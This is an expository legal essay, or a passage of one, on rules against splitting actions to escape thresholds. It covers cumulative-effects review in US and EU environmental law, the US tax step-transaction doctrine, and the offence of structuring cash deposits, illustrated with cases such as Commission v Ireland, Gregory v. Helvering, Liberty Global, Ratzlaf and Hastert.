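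This is probably right about other people's future projects, such as the oil wells in *Seven County*, but it is less convincing about past ones. An agency that licenses the seventh factory has to count the first six, because it cannot work out what the new 15 units will do without knowing that the river already carries 90. Earlier projects therefore still matter as part of the existing environment, as the Court assumed in *Kleppe*.

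Agencies may also keep studying cumulative effects voluntarily, and some do. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Forest Service's analysis of the cumulative effects of cutting down burned trees, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *American Whitewater v. United States Forest Service* (2025). The case did not settle what happens when an agency omits such an analysis.

### Irish bogs and the European rule

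European law applies the idea earlier, when a government sets the threshold. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment lets member states use size thresholds for many types of project, but requires an assessment of any project likely to have significant effects. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered whether Ireland had set thresholds that let small projects all escape assessment, however much harm they did in total.

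Ireland's threshold for assessing peat extraction projects was 50 hectares. At least 49 companies were producing peat, and new machinery had transformed the economics of working small sites, but no peat project had ever been assessed. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether the project needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares. Extraction requires drainage, which dries out the bog and changes its vegetation irreversibly, so an assessment at that point would have come too late for much of the site.

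Ireland did have an aggregation rule for new forests. An applicant needed an assessment if the new planting, plus any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years, came to more than 70 hectares. This three-year running total works against one landowner who plants 35 hectares at a time, but it does not add together planting by different landowners. Planting below the threshold had taken place on Pettigo Plateau, an intact blanket bog of about 2,097 hectares. Thirty developers planting 69 hectares each could have covered nearly all of it without an assessment. Ireland replied that the actual planting there was on a very small area.

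It made a similar reply about the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare where a survey had found 59 recent land clearances. They averaged just over four hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold, and totalled 256 hectares, less than 1% of the Burren. That percentage understates the harm, because more than half of the clearances were in areas proposed for protection and the survey recorded the loss of irreplaceable ancient field systems and holy wells.

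Ireland also objected that the European Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law. A state may not set a threshold that exempts practically all projects of some type, unless those projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. It must also make sure that developers cannot defeat the directive by splitting projects. Ireland had failed to do this for peat extraction, new forests and land reclamation.

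The Court did not reach the same conclusion about sheep farming, because the Commission had not proved that sheep farming as practised in Ireland was a "project" under the directive. The Court did accept that flocks had grown without restraint, encouraged by subsidies, and that this might harm the environment. Even a rule about cumulative effects can fail to cover gradual growth, such as a few more animals every year, if the rule counts only projects.

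*Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a compilation, records later judgments that repeat the rule on splitting. In one of them, *Regione Puglia*, the Court held that splitting an exploration project did not in itself infringe the hydrocarbons directive. It also said that authorities may have to consider the cumulative effects of such projects, so that nobody can use splitting to get around EU law. A company may therefore be free to apply for several small permits but unable to avoid an assessment by doing so.

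Enforcing the Irish judgment has taken far longer than winning it. In July 2003 the Commission asked for a fine of €21,600 a day, according to a ministerial statement in the Irish parliament's records (Oireachtas, 2005). Ireland then adopted regulations that generally exempted peat extraction only below 10 hectares. In June 2026 the Commission announced that it was taking Ireland back to court. Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted that Ireland had changed its legislation and that its environmental agency had acted against private commercial sites above 50 hectares. The Commission complains that significant cutting continues without permission or assessment, especially on smaller sites, and that local enforcement is lacking. Lowering a threshold has little effect unless someone monitors the many small sites it newly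 covers.

### The last applicant

The main difficulty with counting every project's effects together is that review has no natural end. Almost every project adds something to traffic, noise or carbon emissions, so a reviewer could always include one more neighbouring project. Counting everything can also be unfair. The owner of the seventh factory on a river may have to pay for a study of the whole river and then lose the permit, although the other six discharge just as much. The newest project is also not necessarily the one to refuse, since the first factory might make plastic toys and the seventh insulin. And if people expect the last applicant to lose, they have a reason to build early, which makes the harm happen sooner.

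Irish families have traditionally cut turf from the bog for their own use, and the government argued before the Court of Justice that an assessment would cost so much compared with the likely return that all such cutting would stop. This is the fixed-cost argument for having thresholds, and it is a good reason not to require a full study of every small plot. But Ireland's own rules for quarries offered a cheaper solution. Quarries above 5 hectares always needed an assessment, while smaller ones needed one only if the local authority thought significant effects were likely. A brief check like this costs the applicant much less than a full study, and the authority can take neighbouring sites into account when making it.

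Because the study has no natural end, courts have limited what counts. The rule about reasonably foreseeable projects excludes vague plans like Meteor, and the "manageable line" in *Seven County* lets agencies exclude much more. These limits shorten the study, but they do not help whoever builds the seventh factory, because the six before it are neither vague nor hard to find.

An area-wide assessment helps more. A public authority studies the whole river before most of the applications arrive, and each applicant then has to show only that the new project fits within what the authority studied. The Forest Service did something similar for Twisp. It did not yet know exactly which trees it would cut over the next twenty years, so it assessed the maximum effect by assuming it would carry out every treatment it might use. The court called this a close case but accepted the assessment because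 the area was fairly small and the agency had mapped the possible treatments unit by unit. A court in Alaska had rejected a plan of the same type for 1.8 million acres that did not give the locations of the logging or the roads.

Assessing the area once can also save time. The Forest Service estimated that approving Twisp in four or five phases would roughly triple the time spent on analysis and implementation. But an area-wide study can go out of date, as the Twisp draft did when the forest caught fire ten months later. Somebody also has to pay for the study before there are applicants to charge.

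The other usual answer is a cap on the total. Suppose the authority limits waste in the river to 98 units and divides this equally among the seven factories. Each factory, including the newcomer, may discharge 14 units, so the six older ones must each cut their waste by one unit. If the owners can trade allowances, the insulin factory can buy some from the toy factory, and the order of arrival matters much less. A cap needs a common unit, which exists for waste in a river but not for environmental harm in general. The authority also needs the legal power to reopen old permits. Without it, the six older factories keep their 90 units and the seventh can have only 8, so the burden of limiting the total again falls on the last applicant.

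## When tax law treats several steps as one transaction

An environmental authority can count the waste from a neighbouring factory without deciding whether the two factories are one project. Tax officials can seldom avoid that kind of question, because income tax falls on transactions, such as sales and mergers, and somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Business dealings often have no natural boundaries, so a well-advised taxpayer can divide a taxable sale into a series of tax-free steps. Under the step-transaction doctrine, American courts may combine formally separate steps and tax them as a single transaction.

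The step transaction doctrine is a test of whether steps are linked, like the independent utility test in environmental review. Courts use three versions of it, which can give different answers on the same facts.

### From Gregory to Clark

The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory was the sole owner of a company that held 1,000 shares in a second company. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, a summary for law students, dates the steps she took instead. On 18 September 1928 she created a new company called Averill. On 21 September her old company transferred the shares to Averill, which issued all its stock to her. Within days she dissolved Averill, received the shares and sold them. The law let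 shareholders receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, and on paper this was one, so Gregory reported only a capital gain.

The Court accepted that she had followed the terms of the statute but ruled against her anyway. Averill had done no business, and nobody had intended it to do any. The justices called the arrangement "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance" and held that no reorganisation had taken place.

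Ten years later, *Court Holding* (1945) concerned a couple whose company owned only an apartment building. The company had agreed orally to sell the building to its tenants when its lawyer realised it would owe a large tax on the sale. The couple dissolved the company, took the building themselves and sold it to the same tenants, who got credit for the $1,000 they had already paid. The Court taxed the company as the seller. In the law review article *Attacking Tax Shelters*, Grossberg (2018) points out that the justices did not yet distinguish the doctrine from the broader principle that substance matters more than form.

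The modern wording comes from *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark et ux* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that a court may not consider "interrelated yet formally distinct steps in an integrated transaction" apart from the transaction as a whole. The rule helped the taxpayer in that case. Clark had exchanged his company's stock for stock in the buyer plus some cash, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to tax the cash as a separate dividend from his old company. The Court looked at the whole exchange and treated the cash as part of the price.

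### The three tests

The binding-commitment test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). In 1961 a telephone company offered its shareholders about 57% of the stock in a new subsidiary, and in 1963 it offered them the rest. The shareholders could receive the stock tax-free only if the company parted with at least 80% of it, so they wanted the two offers to count as one. The Supreme Court refused because nothing in 1961 had obliged the company to make the second offer. The Court wrote that before one transaction can be called a first step, "there must be a binding commitment to take the later steps". Because income tax is annual, the Court did not want one year's tax to depend on later events that might never happen.

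Under the mutual interdependence test, a court combines steps if the legal relations created by one of them would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series", even if nobody was legally obliged to complete it. The Tax Court applied this test in *American Bantam Car* (1948). The founders of a car company had exchanged assets for its stock, and already planned to pass some of that stock to the underwriters who would sell the company's other shares. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) cites the case as one where the court kept the steps separate despite a prearranged plan to dispose of a controlling holding. The founders had reason to set up the company even if the underwriters never earned their share.

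Under the end-result test, a court combines steps if they were "component parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach the final result. The leading case is *King Enterprises* (1969). In September 1959 Minute Maid bought all the stock of Tenco, a coffee producer, paying a little over half the price in its own stock and the rest in cash and promissory notes. It merged Tenco into itself the following spring. King Enterprises, one of Tenco's eleven shareholders, argued that the purchase and the merger were a single tax-free reorganisation. The court agreed. No testimony showed that the shareholders had known about the merger when they sold, but the court inferred the plan from how soon the merger followed.

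In *Penrod* (1987), the Tax Court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. The owners of several McDonald's restaurants exchanged them for McDonald's stock and sold most of the stock within a year. The court treated the sale as a separate transaction because it found that the owners had meant to keep the stock when they made the exchange and had changed their minds later.

Courts usually treat binding commitment as the narrowest test, interdependence as the middle one and end result as the broadest. The Tax Court gave this order in *Penrod*, but Grossberg reports that in *Superior Trading* (2011) the same court ranked interdependence as the broadest. The rankings differ because the end-result and interdependence tests each cover cases that the other misses. If someone plans two steps together but each is worth taking alone, the steps meet the end-result test but not the interdependence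 test. If two steps are useless apart but nobody can prove what the taxpayer intended, only the interdependence test will combine them.

### A sale of 25% on three sets of facts

The choice can determine whether someone who forms a company owes tax. An owner who puts property into a company in exchange for its stock pays no tax on the exchange if the owner controls the company, meaning holds at least 80% of its stock, immediately afterwards. This rule is meant to let people incorporate a business without a tax bill, since they have only changed the form in which they own it.

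Suppose an owner bought some land for $10 and it is now worth $100. (The figures are adapted from an example of Grossberg's.) She transfers the land to a new company for all 100 of its shares, then sells 25 of them for $25. If the steps are separate, the transfer is tax-free. Her shares take over the land's original cost, which comes to 10 cents each, so her taxable gain on the sale is:

25 − (25 × 0.10) = $22.50

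If the steps are one transaction, she ends up with only 75% of the company and fails the 80% test. The whole increase in the land's value becomes taxable at once:

100 − 10 = $90

If she sold 20 shares, she would still have exactly 80% and would pay tax on a gain of $18, even if a court combined the steps. Selling one more share would take her below the threshold and could raise the taxable gain to $90. She might therefore sell 20 shares now and five next year, and a court would have to decide whether to combine the two sales.

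Now suppose she signed a contract to sell the 25 shares before she formed the company. This satisfies the binding-commitment test and almost certainly the end-result test. Whether it satisfies the interdependence test depends on why she formed the company. The transfer would have been fruitless without the sale if she formed the company only because the buyer wanted shares instead of a quarter of a field, but not if she needed a company anyway, for instance to limit her liability. A court would probably still combine the steps, since even critics who want a narrower doctrine accept that a binding commitment is enough to justify doing so.

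Next, suppose that she has no buyer and no binding commitment to sell, but has told her accountant that she means to sell a quarter of the company. The end-result test seems to apply, because she intended the sale from the outset, but The Tax Adviser reports two limits on it. Some courts require an understanding between the parties to bring about the final result, and here there is no other party yet. When a sole owner could easily change their mind, the Tax Court has also required compelling evidence of a "firm and fixed plan". In *Weikel* (1986), the owner formed his company while already negotiating with a larger one, and later exchanged his stock for stock in the larger company. The court still treated the steps as separate, because when he formed the company the negotiations were unfinished and his purpose was unclear.

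Finally, suppose that she did not consider selling until a stranger made her an offer a week after she formed the company. Under all three tests, the steps are separate. The shareholdings, dates and money could be the same as in the other versions, but her tax would differ because of what she had promised or planned when she formed the company.

| What existed when she formed the company | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
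|---|---|---|---|
| A signed contract to sell 25% | One transaction | One transaction if the company was pointless without the sale | One transaction |
| An intention to sell, but no buyer | Separate | Separate if the company was useful anyway | One transaction if the plan was firm enough |
| No plan; an offer came later | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The signed contract resembles the one in *Intermountain Lumber* (1976). A sawmill owner named Shook transferred his mill to a new company for 364 shares, nearly all its stock, and on the same day agreed to sell half of them to a business partner, who would pay in instalments. The Tax Court held that Shook did not have control after the transfer, because he had already given up the right to decide whether to keep those shares. If he had been free to keep them, the timing of the sale would not have mattered.

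The taxpayer in *Intermountain Lumber*, which had later bought the sawmill company, wanted this result, and the IRS argued against it. If Shook's original transfer was taxable, the company could value the mill at its price on the day of the transfer instead of at Shook's old cost, and deduct more for depreciation each year. In most fields, the person who takes the steps always gains from keeping them separate, but in tax, people sometimes gain from combining them. A broader test therefore raises more revenue in some cases and loses it in others.

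### Gifts that add up to half a company

The doctrine can also change the measured size of a transfer. A small share in a private company is normally worth less than the same fraction of the company's assets, because the holder cannot control the company and may struggle to find a buyer. Valuers discount the share for this, and the discount tends to shrink as the share grows. Someone who gives away a company in small pieces may therefore owe less gift tax than someone who gives it away in large ones.

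In *Pierre v. Commissioner* (2010), Suzanne Pierre put about $4.25 million in cash and securities into a company. Twelve days later she transferred the whole company to two family trusts, giving each a 9.5% interest and selling each another 40.5% on the same day in return for a promissory note. The gifts fit within her tax-free allowance. The Tax Court found that she had intended from the start to give each trust half the company, and that only the time it took to sign the papers separated the gifts from the sales. It valued each trust's gift and purchase together as a single 50% interest.

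Adding the steps together made surprisingly little difference. A holder of 50% can block decisions but can't make them alone, so the discount fell by only about one percentage point, from a little over 36%. Half the company's assets came to about $2.1 million, so one point was worth roughly $21,000 for each trust. Aggregation would matter far more if it took a holding past 50%. Two separate gifts of 30% would each get the discount for a minority owner, whereas a single gift of 60% would give the recipient control.

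The government was less successful in *Linton v. United States* (2011), where a couple put cash, securities and land into a company and gave interests in it to trusts for their four children. The IRS wanted to combine the funding of the company with the gifts, so that the gifts would be taxed as cash and property at full value rather than as company interests at a discount. As Grossberg recounts, the appeals court held that none of the three tests entitled the government to win without a trial. Placing assets in such a company was reasonable "with or without any subsequent gift", and the children received the company interests the couple had wanted them to have. *Pierre* was simpler because the court added together two transfers of the same thing to the same trust and did not have to decide that a family's company should be disregarded.

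### What courts will not combine

Courts may combine or ignore steps that people took, but they generally may not invent new ones. The best-known authority is *Esmark* (1988), in which Mobil wanted an oil business owned by a company called Esmark. Mobil bought a large block of Esmark's stock from the public, then traded it to Esmark for the business. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the business to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own stock. The Tax Court refused because that would have added steps that never happened. Mobil had really owned the stock, if only briefly, and an overall plan did not by itself justify recasting the deal. In a later case, quoted by The Tax Adviser, the same court required the IRS to offer a plausible alternative account that explains "ALL the results of the transaction".

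The main issue in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc., et al. v. U.S.* (Brorby, 1991) was the difference between a real step and an empty one. A grocery group owned 99.97% of a holding company that had lost value. Under the tax code, a parent that owns at least 80% of a subsidiary cannot claim a loss when it liquidates the subsidiary. In December 1980 the group merged the holding company into a buyer's company for $300,000 in cash and a promissory note of about $9 million. Immediately afterwards it bought back everything except one grocery store, for the amount of the note plus the cash paid to minority shareholders. It then claimed a loss of $2,353,258, arguing that its ownership had momentarily fallen from 99.97% to zero. The court disallowed the loss, treating the merger and buyback agreements as one because the terms of each made it depend on the other.

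The group had relied on *Granite Trust* (1956), in which a bank wanted to claim a similar loss. The bank sold 20.5% of its subsidiary's stock to get below 80%, and later sold a few more shares and gave two to charity to fall within another exception. The court allowed the loss, ruling only on the later transfers. It found no sign of an understanding that the bank would keep an interest in the stock. If the buyers had gone bankrupt the next day, their creditors could have taken the shares. The court also read the statute as a list of conditions that taxpayers could choose whether to meet. A person who really gives up part of a holding to get below a threshold ends up owning less than someone who keeps it all, even if tax was the only motive.

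A longer gap between steps counts against combining them, but there is no fixed look-back period. Grossberg notes that courts have combined events five years apart and refused to combine events thirty minutes apart. In some areas of tax law, however, regulations presume that two events are part of one plan if they occur within a stated period.

Independent business reasons also count in the taxpayer's favour, but they are not decisive. In *True v. United States* (1999), a family owned oil companies and a ranching partnership. One oil company bought ranch land and traded it to the other for oil leases, and the land then passed through the family to the ranching partnership. This let the family claim deductions a second time on leases whose cost they had already written off. The family said the first company bought the land because it had more cash available. The court saw no business reason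 for oil companies to buy ranches, and held that a business purpose, though relevant, does not prevent a court from combining the steps.

### Whether a transaction counts at all

Courts have a separate doctrine, called economic substance, for transactions that achieve nothing except a lower tax bill. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A court that finds no economic substance disallows the tax benefit.

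A court uses the step-transaction doctrine to decide how many transactions there were, and the economic substance doctrine to decide whether to recognize a transaction for tax purposes once it has identified one. A step can fail one test and pass the other. The sale of 25 shares in the earlier example has economic substance, since a new investor now owns a quarter of the company, but it may still belong to the same transaction as the transfer of the land. A single pointless transfer may lack economic substance even though there is no other step to combine it with.

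Judges sometimes confuse the two doctrines. In *GSS Holdings* (2023), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the court for claims against the federal government, set aside a ruling that had denied a company's claimed loss. The trial judge had mixed elements of both doctrines, and the appeals court sent the case back for a decision that applied them separately. The distinction matters because a plan to reach a certain result is central to the end-result test but is not a sign that a transaction lacks substance.

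The doctrines still work together, because nobody can judge the substance of a transaction without knowing where it starts and stops. That point decided the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, wanted to sell its interest in a Belgian business at a gain of $2.4 billion. Its advisers had found a gap in the 2017 tax law and designed a four-step plan, Project Soy, which the company carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps, all inside the group, created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper for the Belgian business. The fourth was the sale, to Liberty Global's own British parent. Because of the paper earnings, the company could treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

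Liberty Global admitted that steps one to three had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued that the doctrine did not apply to them because they were ordinary acts, such as forming a company or choosing how to classify one, which Congress had meant to leave alone. The court held that it had to examine Project Soy as a whole, because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions and the company had conceded that it would probably not have taken the early steps without the sale. The judges reasoned that advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by building it out of ordinary acts. The court did not decide whether such acts are exempt when they stand alone.

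The government won in April 2026, and Liberty Global owed tax on the full gain. In August the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three of its twelve active judges voted to rehear it. Judge Eid, who had dissented in April, objected that the statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant" and that her colleagues had left the word with almost no meaning. In *Patel* (2025) the Tax Court had held that relevance is a separate question that a judge must answer first, so the law is not settled nationally.

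The judges also treated the four steps as one when they decided that the doctrine applied, then disregarded three of them and taxed the fourth. A court that combines steps for one purpose and separates them for another should explain why. Liberty Global argued that the doctrine must apply to all of the steps or to none, but it had not raised this in the trial court, so the appeals court declined to consider the argument and did not have to explain its approach. One defense of this approach is that the sale was the only step with a result outside the tax return.

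### Hand's maxim and the complaint of unpredictability

The usual objection to this approach comes from Learned Hand, who wrote the appeals court opinion in *Gregory* before the case reached the Supreme Court. He wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible, and that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". He repeated the point in 1947, and the Supreme Court quoted it with approval in 1992. If people may choose the cheapest lawful route, it seems unfair for a court to tax them as though they had taken a more expensive one.

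Yet Hand ruled against Gregory in that same opinion. He argued that a sentence in a statute may mean more than its separate words, and that Congress had written the rule on reorganisations for people rearranging a business. This largely answers the objection. The maxim protects a taxpayer who chooses between two courses that the law treats differently, as the bank did in *Granite Trust*, but it does not oblige a court to accept the taxpayer's description of which course they took.

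A stronger complaint is that nobody can predict what a court will decide. *King Enterprises* is hard to reconcile with *Heintz* (1955). In *Heintz*, the owners of an aircraft-parts maker signed an agreement to sell its stock on 4 March 1946 and closed the sale on 5 March, and the company merged into the buyer on 6 March. Both companies had approved the merger before the stock agreement was signed, yet the Tax Court treated the sale and the merger as separate transactions. The court in *King Enterprises* combined a sale and a merger that were about eight months apart, even though the sellers may not have known that a merger was coming.

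The choice of test can decide a case, as it nearly did in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois* (1982). McDonald's wanted to buy out a group of franchise owners it had fallen out with. The owners wanted cash, but McDonald's needed to pay in stock for accounting reasons. In April 1973 it gave them 361,235 shares that they could not yet sell freely, and the right to make the company register the shares for public sale. They sold nearly all of them that October. The Tax Court thought the interdependence test could be met only if the owners had been legally bound to sell, so it kept the steps separate. The appeals court called the test "more practical and less legalistic than that" and reversed, because the owners would never have agreed to the merger without a way to turn the stock into cash. It also held that the deal met the binding-commitment test, because a prompt sale had been extremely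 likely. Grossberg objects that this second holding replaces an obligation with a probability and makes two of the tests almost the same.

In *McDonald's*, *Linton* and *Superior Trading*, the courts went through all three tests, so these examples do not show that judges pick a test to suit the result they want. There is also some evidence that outcomes are more regular than the opinions suggest. Blank and Staudt studied every Supreme Court case since 1909 in which the government alleged a corporate tax sham, and found that a few factual features, including the presence of several steps, accounted for most of the decisions. This is of limited help to ordinary taxpayers, whose cases will almost certainly never reach the Supreme Court. Even IRS rulings can depend on form. The Tax Adviser describes two, from 2001 and 2008, in which a parent company acquired all of a target's assets with much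 the same economic result. The tax treatment differed because the last step was a merger in one and a liquidation in the other.

Scholars have proposed several replacements. Stephen Bowen would abolish the end-result test and combine steps only where a contract or some economic compulsion, such as a threatened foreclosure, forces one to follow another. This would be more predictable, but it would probably have reversed the result in the McDonald's case, where the taxpayers, McDonald's own subsidiaries, won because the court combined the steps even though nothing had compelled the franchise owners to sell. Joshua Rosenberg would let ordinary contract law decide which exchanges belong together, then examine separately whether the taxpayer was avoiding tax, and withdraw only the part of the benefit that the avoidance produced. This partial remedy would soften the jump from $22.50 to $90, but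 it would also draw judges into many more arguments about motive.

Grossberg would replace the three tests with two, depending on whether the parties are related. When they are unrelated, a court would combine steps if their documents and conduct showed a mutual intention to treat the steps as one. When they are related, as in *True*, a court would ask whether unrelated businesses in the same position would have used similar steps. Relatives and companies under common ownership don't need to write their plans down, so a test based on documents would miss those plans. Grossberg would make an exception where one unrelated party pays no tax and can agree to any form the other wants, as a pension fund might.

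The best part of this proposal is that it applies the stricter test to related parties, who risk the least by splitting a deal. Strangers risk the other side backing out at every step, whereas a family that moves land among its own companies takes hardly any risk. The related-party test itself is a weaker part of the proposal. Grossberg complains that the interdependence test makes judges guess what a reasonable businessperson would do, but then asks them to make a similar guess about families and corporate groups. A judge can do that only if unrelated businesses have done something comparable, and they may never have done anything like Project Soy. Grossberg would count that absence against the taxpayer, who could rebut it by showing that each step had real economic effects.

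## Cash reporting and the offence of structuring

Someone who splits a cash deposit can go to prison, while a taxpayer who loses an argument about which steps to combine usually owes more tax, perhaps with a penalty. American law has two separate rules on cash, which people often confuse. A bank must report a daily cash total above $10,000, whatever the customer intended. The ban on structuring applies to the customer and depends on whether they split the cash to avoid that report.

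### The bank's daily total

The bank files its report, called a currency transaction report, with FinCEN at the Treasury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of transactions in currency* requires one for each deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 in cash, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report. The bank must first check the customer's identity, and it may not write "known customer" on the form instead.

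When a bank adds up a customer's smaller transactions for the business day, it totals cash in and cash out separately. A shopkeeper who deposits $7,000 in the morning and withdraws $6,000 in the afternoon has handled $13,000, but neither total is above the threshold. Deposits into different accounts still count toward the same total. FinCEN gives the example of a person who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. The bank must report the $11,000 if it knows that the same person made both deposits.

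A bank cannot avoid this duty by treating each cheque as a separate transaction. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash at a time with several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank argued that the law had not given it fair warning that it had to report these withdrawals, but the appeals court upheld its conviction.

### Four deposits of $9,000

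Suppose someone has $36,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 of it on each of four consecutive days. Because each day's total is only $9,000, the bank files no currency transaction report, although it would have filed one for a single deposit of $36,000. If the customer split the cash to prevent that report, they have committed the offence of structuring. But a restaurant owner who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening has broken no law, even though the two bank statements look the same.

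The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report, to help someone else do so, or to attempt it. Because attempts count, a customer can be guilty even if the bank recognizes the plan and files the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

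The regulation covers transactions "in any amount", but the Senate committee that proposed the offence explained that someone who split $2,000 into four transactions of $500 would not be liable, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have needed a report. An IRS manual similarly told examiners to show that a person had enough money for a single reportable transaction and split the money to avoid the report.

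### Anzalone and the 1986 statute

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 had no rule against structuring for its first sixteen years. It allowed the Treasury to require reports from banks and from anyone else who took part in a transaction, but the Treasury required them only from banks. Prosecutors had to charge customers under general laws against concealing facts from the government or causing someone else to commit an offence.

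*United States v. Anzalone*, decided by the First Circuit federal appeals court in 1985, concerned twelve cheques bought from the same bank. Anzalone bought three on 13 November 1980, for $8,500 each, and nine more between 18 November and 1 December, for $75,000 in all and no more than $10,000 each. All twelve went to a stockbroker to pay for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The government argued that the purchases were one transaction and that Anzalone had a duty to tell the bank so.

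The court reversed his conviction because neither the statute nor the regulations imposed such a duty on customers. It quoted a 1981 report to Congress, which said the regulations "did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction into several smaller transactions". The Treasury had known about flaws in the regulations since 1975. The judges wrote that the government should use "plain language" if it wanted to impose a duty on customers.

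A concurring judge thought the purchases on 13 November were different from the rest. Anzalone bought one cheque at one branch that day and two from different tellers at another. Together they came to more than $10,000, so the bank had a duty to report them, and splitting the purchases could only hide that duty from the bank. He spread the later cheques over several days, which prevented a duty from arising. The judge could see why hiding an existing duty might be a crime, but thought it strange that the government should jail someone for buying one cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday.

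Other appeals courts had upheld convictions for similar conduct. In *Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant used about $185,200 to buy some 21 cheques under various names, some of them false. In October 1986 Congress settled the disagreement by making structuring an offence in itself. The Senate committee said it meant to overturn the result in *Anzalone* and to cover structuring whether or not any single transaction needed a report.

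Congress could have required banks to add up each customer's cash over a week or a month. A weekly total would have caught the four deposits of $9,000, but also the restaurant's deposits. It would have missed a customer who used a different bank each day, since a bank can't add up deposits it doesn't know about. Congress instead banned splitting transactions to avoid a report, which covers any number of banks and days without requiring more currency transaction reports on honest customers. But enforcing the ban requires finding out why people made their deposits as they did.

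### Ratzlaf and the word "willfully"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much a customer had to know to be guilty of structuring. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque, and they provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks told him they had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife each asked for a cheque, then cancelled when they heard that this would mean a report.

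Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had meant to avoid them, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that structuring was a crime. Five of the nine justices agreed. The penalty clause applied to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant knowing that structuring was illegal.

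She also denied that structuring is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must know it is forbidden. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. People may lawfully split many other transactions. When an 1862 law put a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, a debtor could avoid the duty by paying $20 with two cheques for $10. At the time of *Ratzlaf*, a parent could give a child $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without having to report either gift for tax.

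Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, answered that ignorance of the law is generally no defence. He thought the comparison with tax was poor, because people can arrange their affairs around tax law's many thresholds without defeating its purpose, but someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report exists to provide. He predicted the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that a jury could infer from a defendant's conduct that they knew structuring was illegal, as juries already did in cases about other reporting duties.

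In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress gave structuring its own penalty clause and left out the word "willfully".

### How prosecutors prove purpose

The government must now prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS (TIGTA), sets out these three requirements. The government doesn't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime.

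Few people write down why they deposited $9,000, so investigators usually have to infer the reason. The IRS warned examiners in its manual that "accounting entries are not evidence of a structuring violation". It told them to ask open questions, such as what the person knew about currency transaction reports and who had told them about the reports, and to look for legitimate reasons for the pattern. This method may be hard to apply to AI systems, partly because much of it depends on questioning a person.

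The cash withdrawals of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, show an unusually clear pattern. According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement*, he agreed in 2010 to pay $3.5 million to someone he had wronged decades earlier, as compensation and to keep the matter secret. Between June 2010 and April 2012 he withdrew $50,000 in cash fifteen times. In April 2012 bank staff asked him about these withdrawals. From July 2012 he took out less than $10,000 at a time, and by December 2014 he had made at least 106 such withdrawals from four banks, totaling $952,000, or about $8,980 on average.

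Throughout this period Hastert still handed over the money in bundles of $50,000, and later $100,000, so a reduced need for cash could not explain the smaller withdrawals. The change also came within three months of the bank's questions. If he had withdrawn $9,000 at a time from the beginning, the same total would have been much weaker evidence that he was trying to avoid cash reporting. No jury had to infer his purpose, because he pleaded guilty and admitted it.

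The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. John Dennis Hastert*, charged him with structuring and with lying to the FBI, but did not allege that the money came from crime. The ABA Journal reports that in 2016 the judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, although the sentencing guidelines called for no more than six. The judge called him a "serial child molester", so the sentence is weak evidence of what a court would normally impose for structuring alone.

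### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also take structured money without charging anyone, through a civil action against the money itself. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but in a civil case the government needs only probable cause to seize the money, and it can keep the money by showing that it was more likely than not structured.

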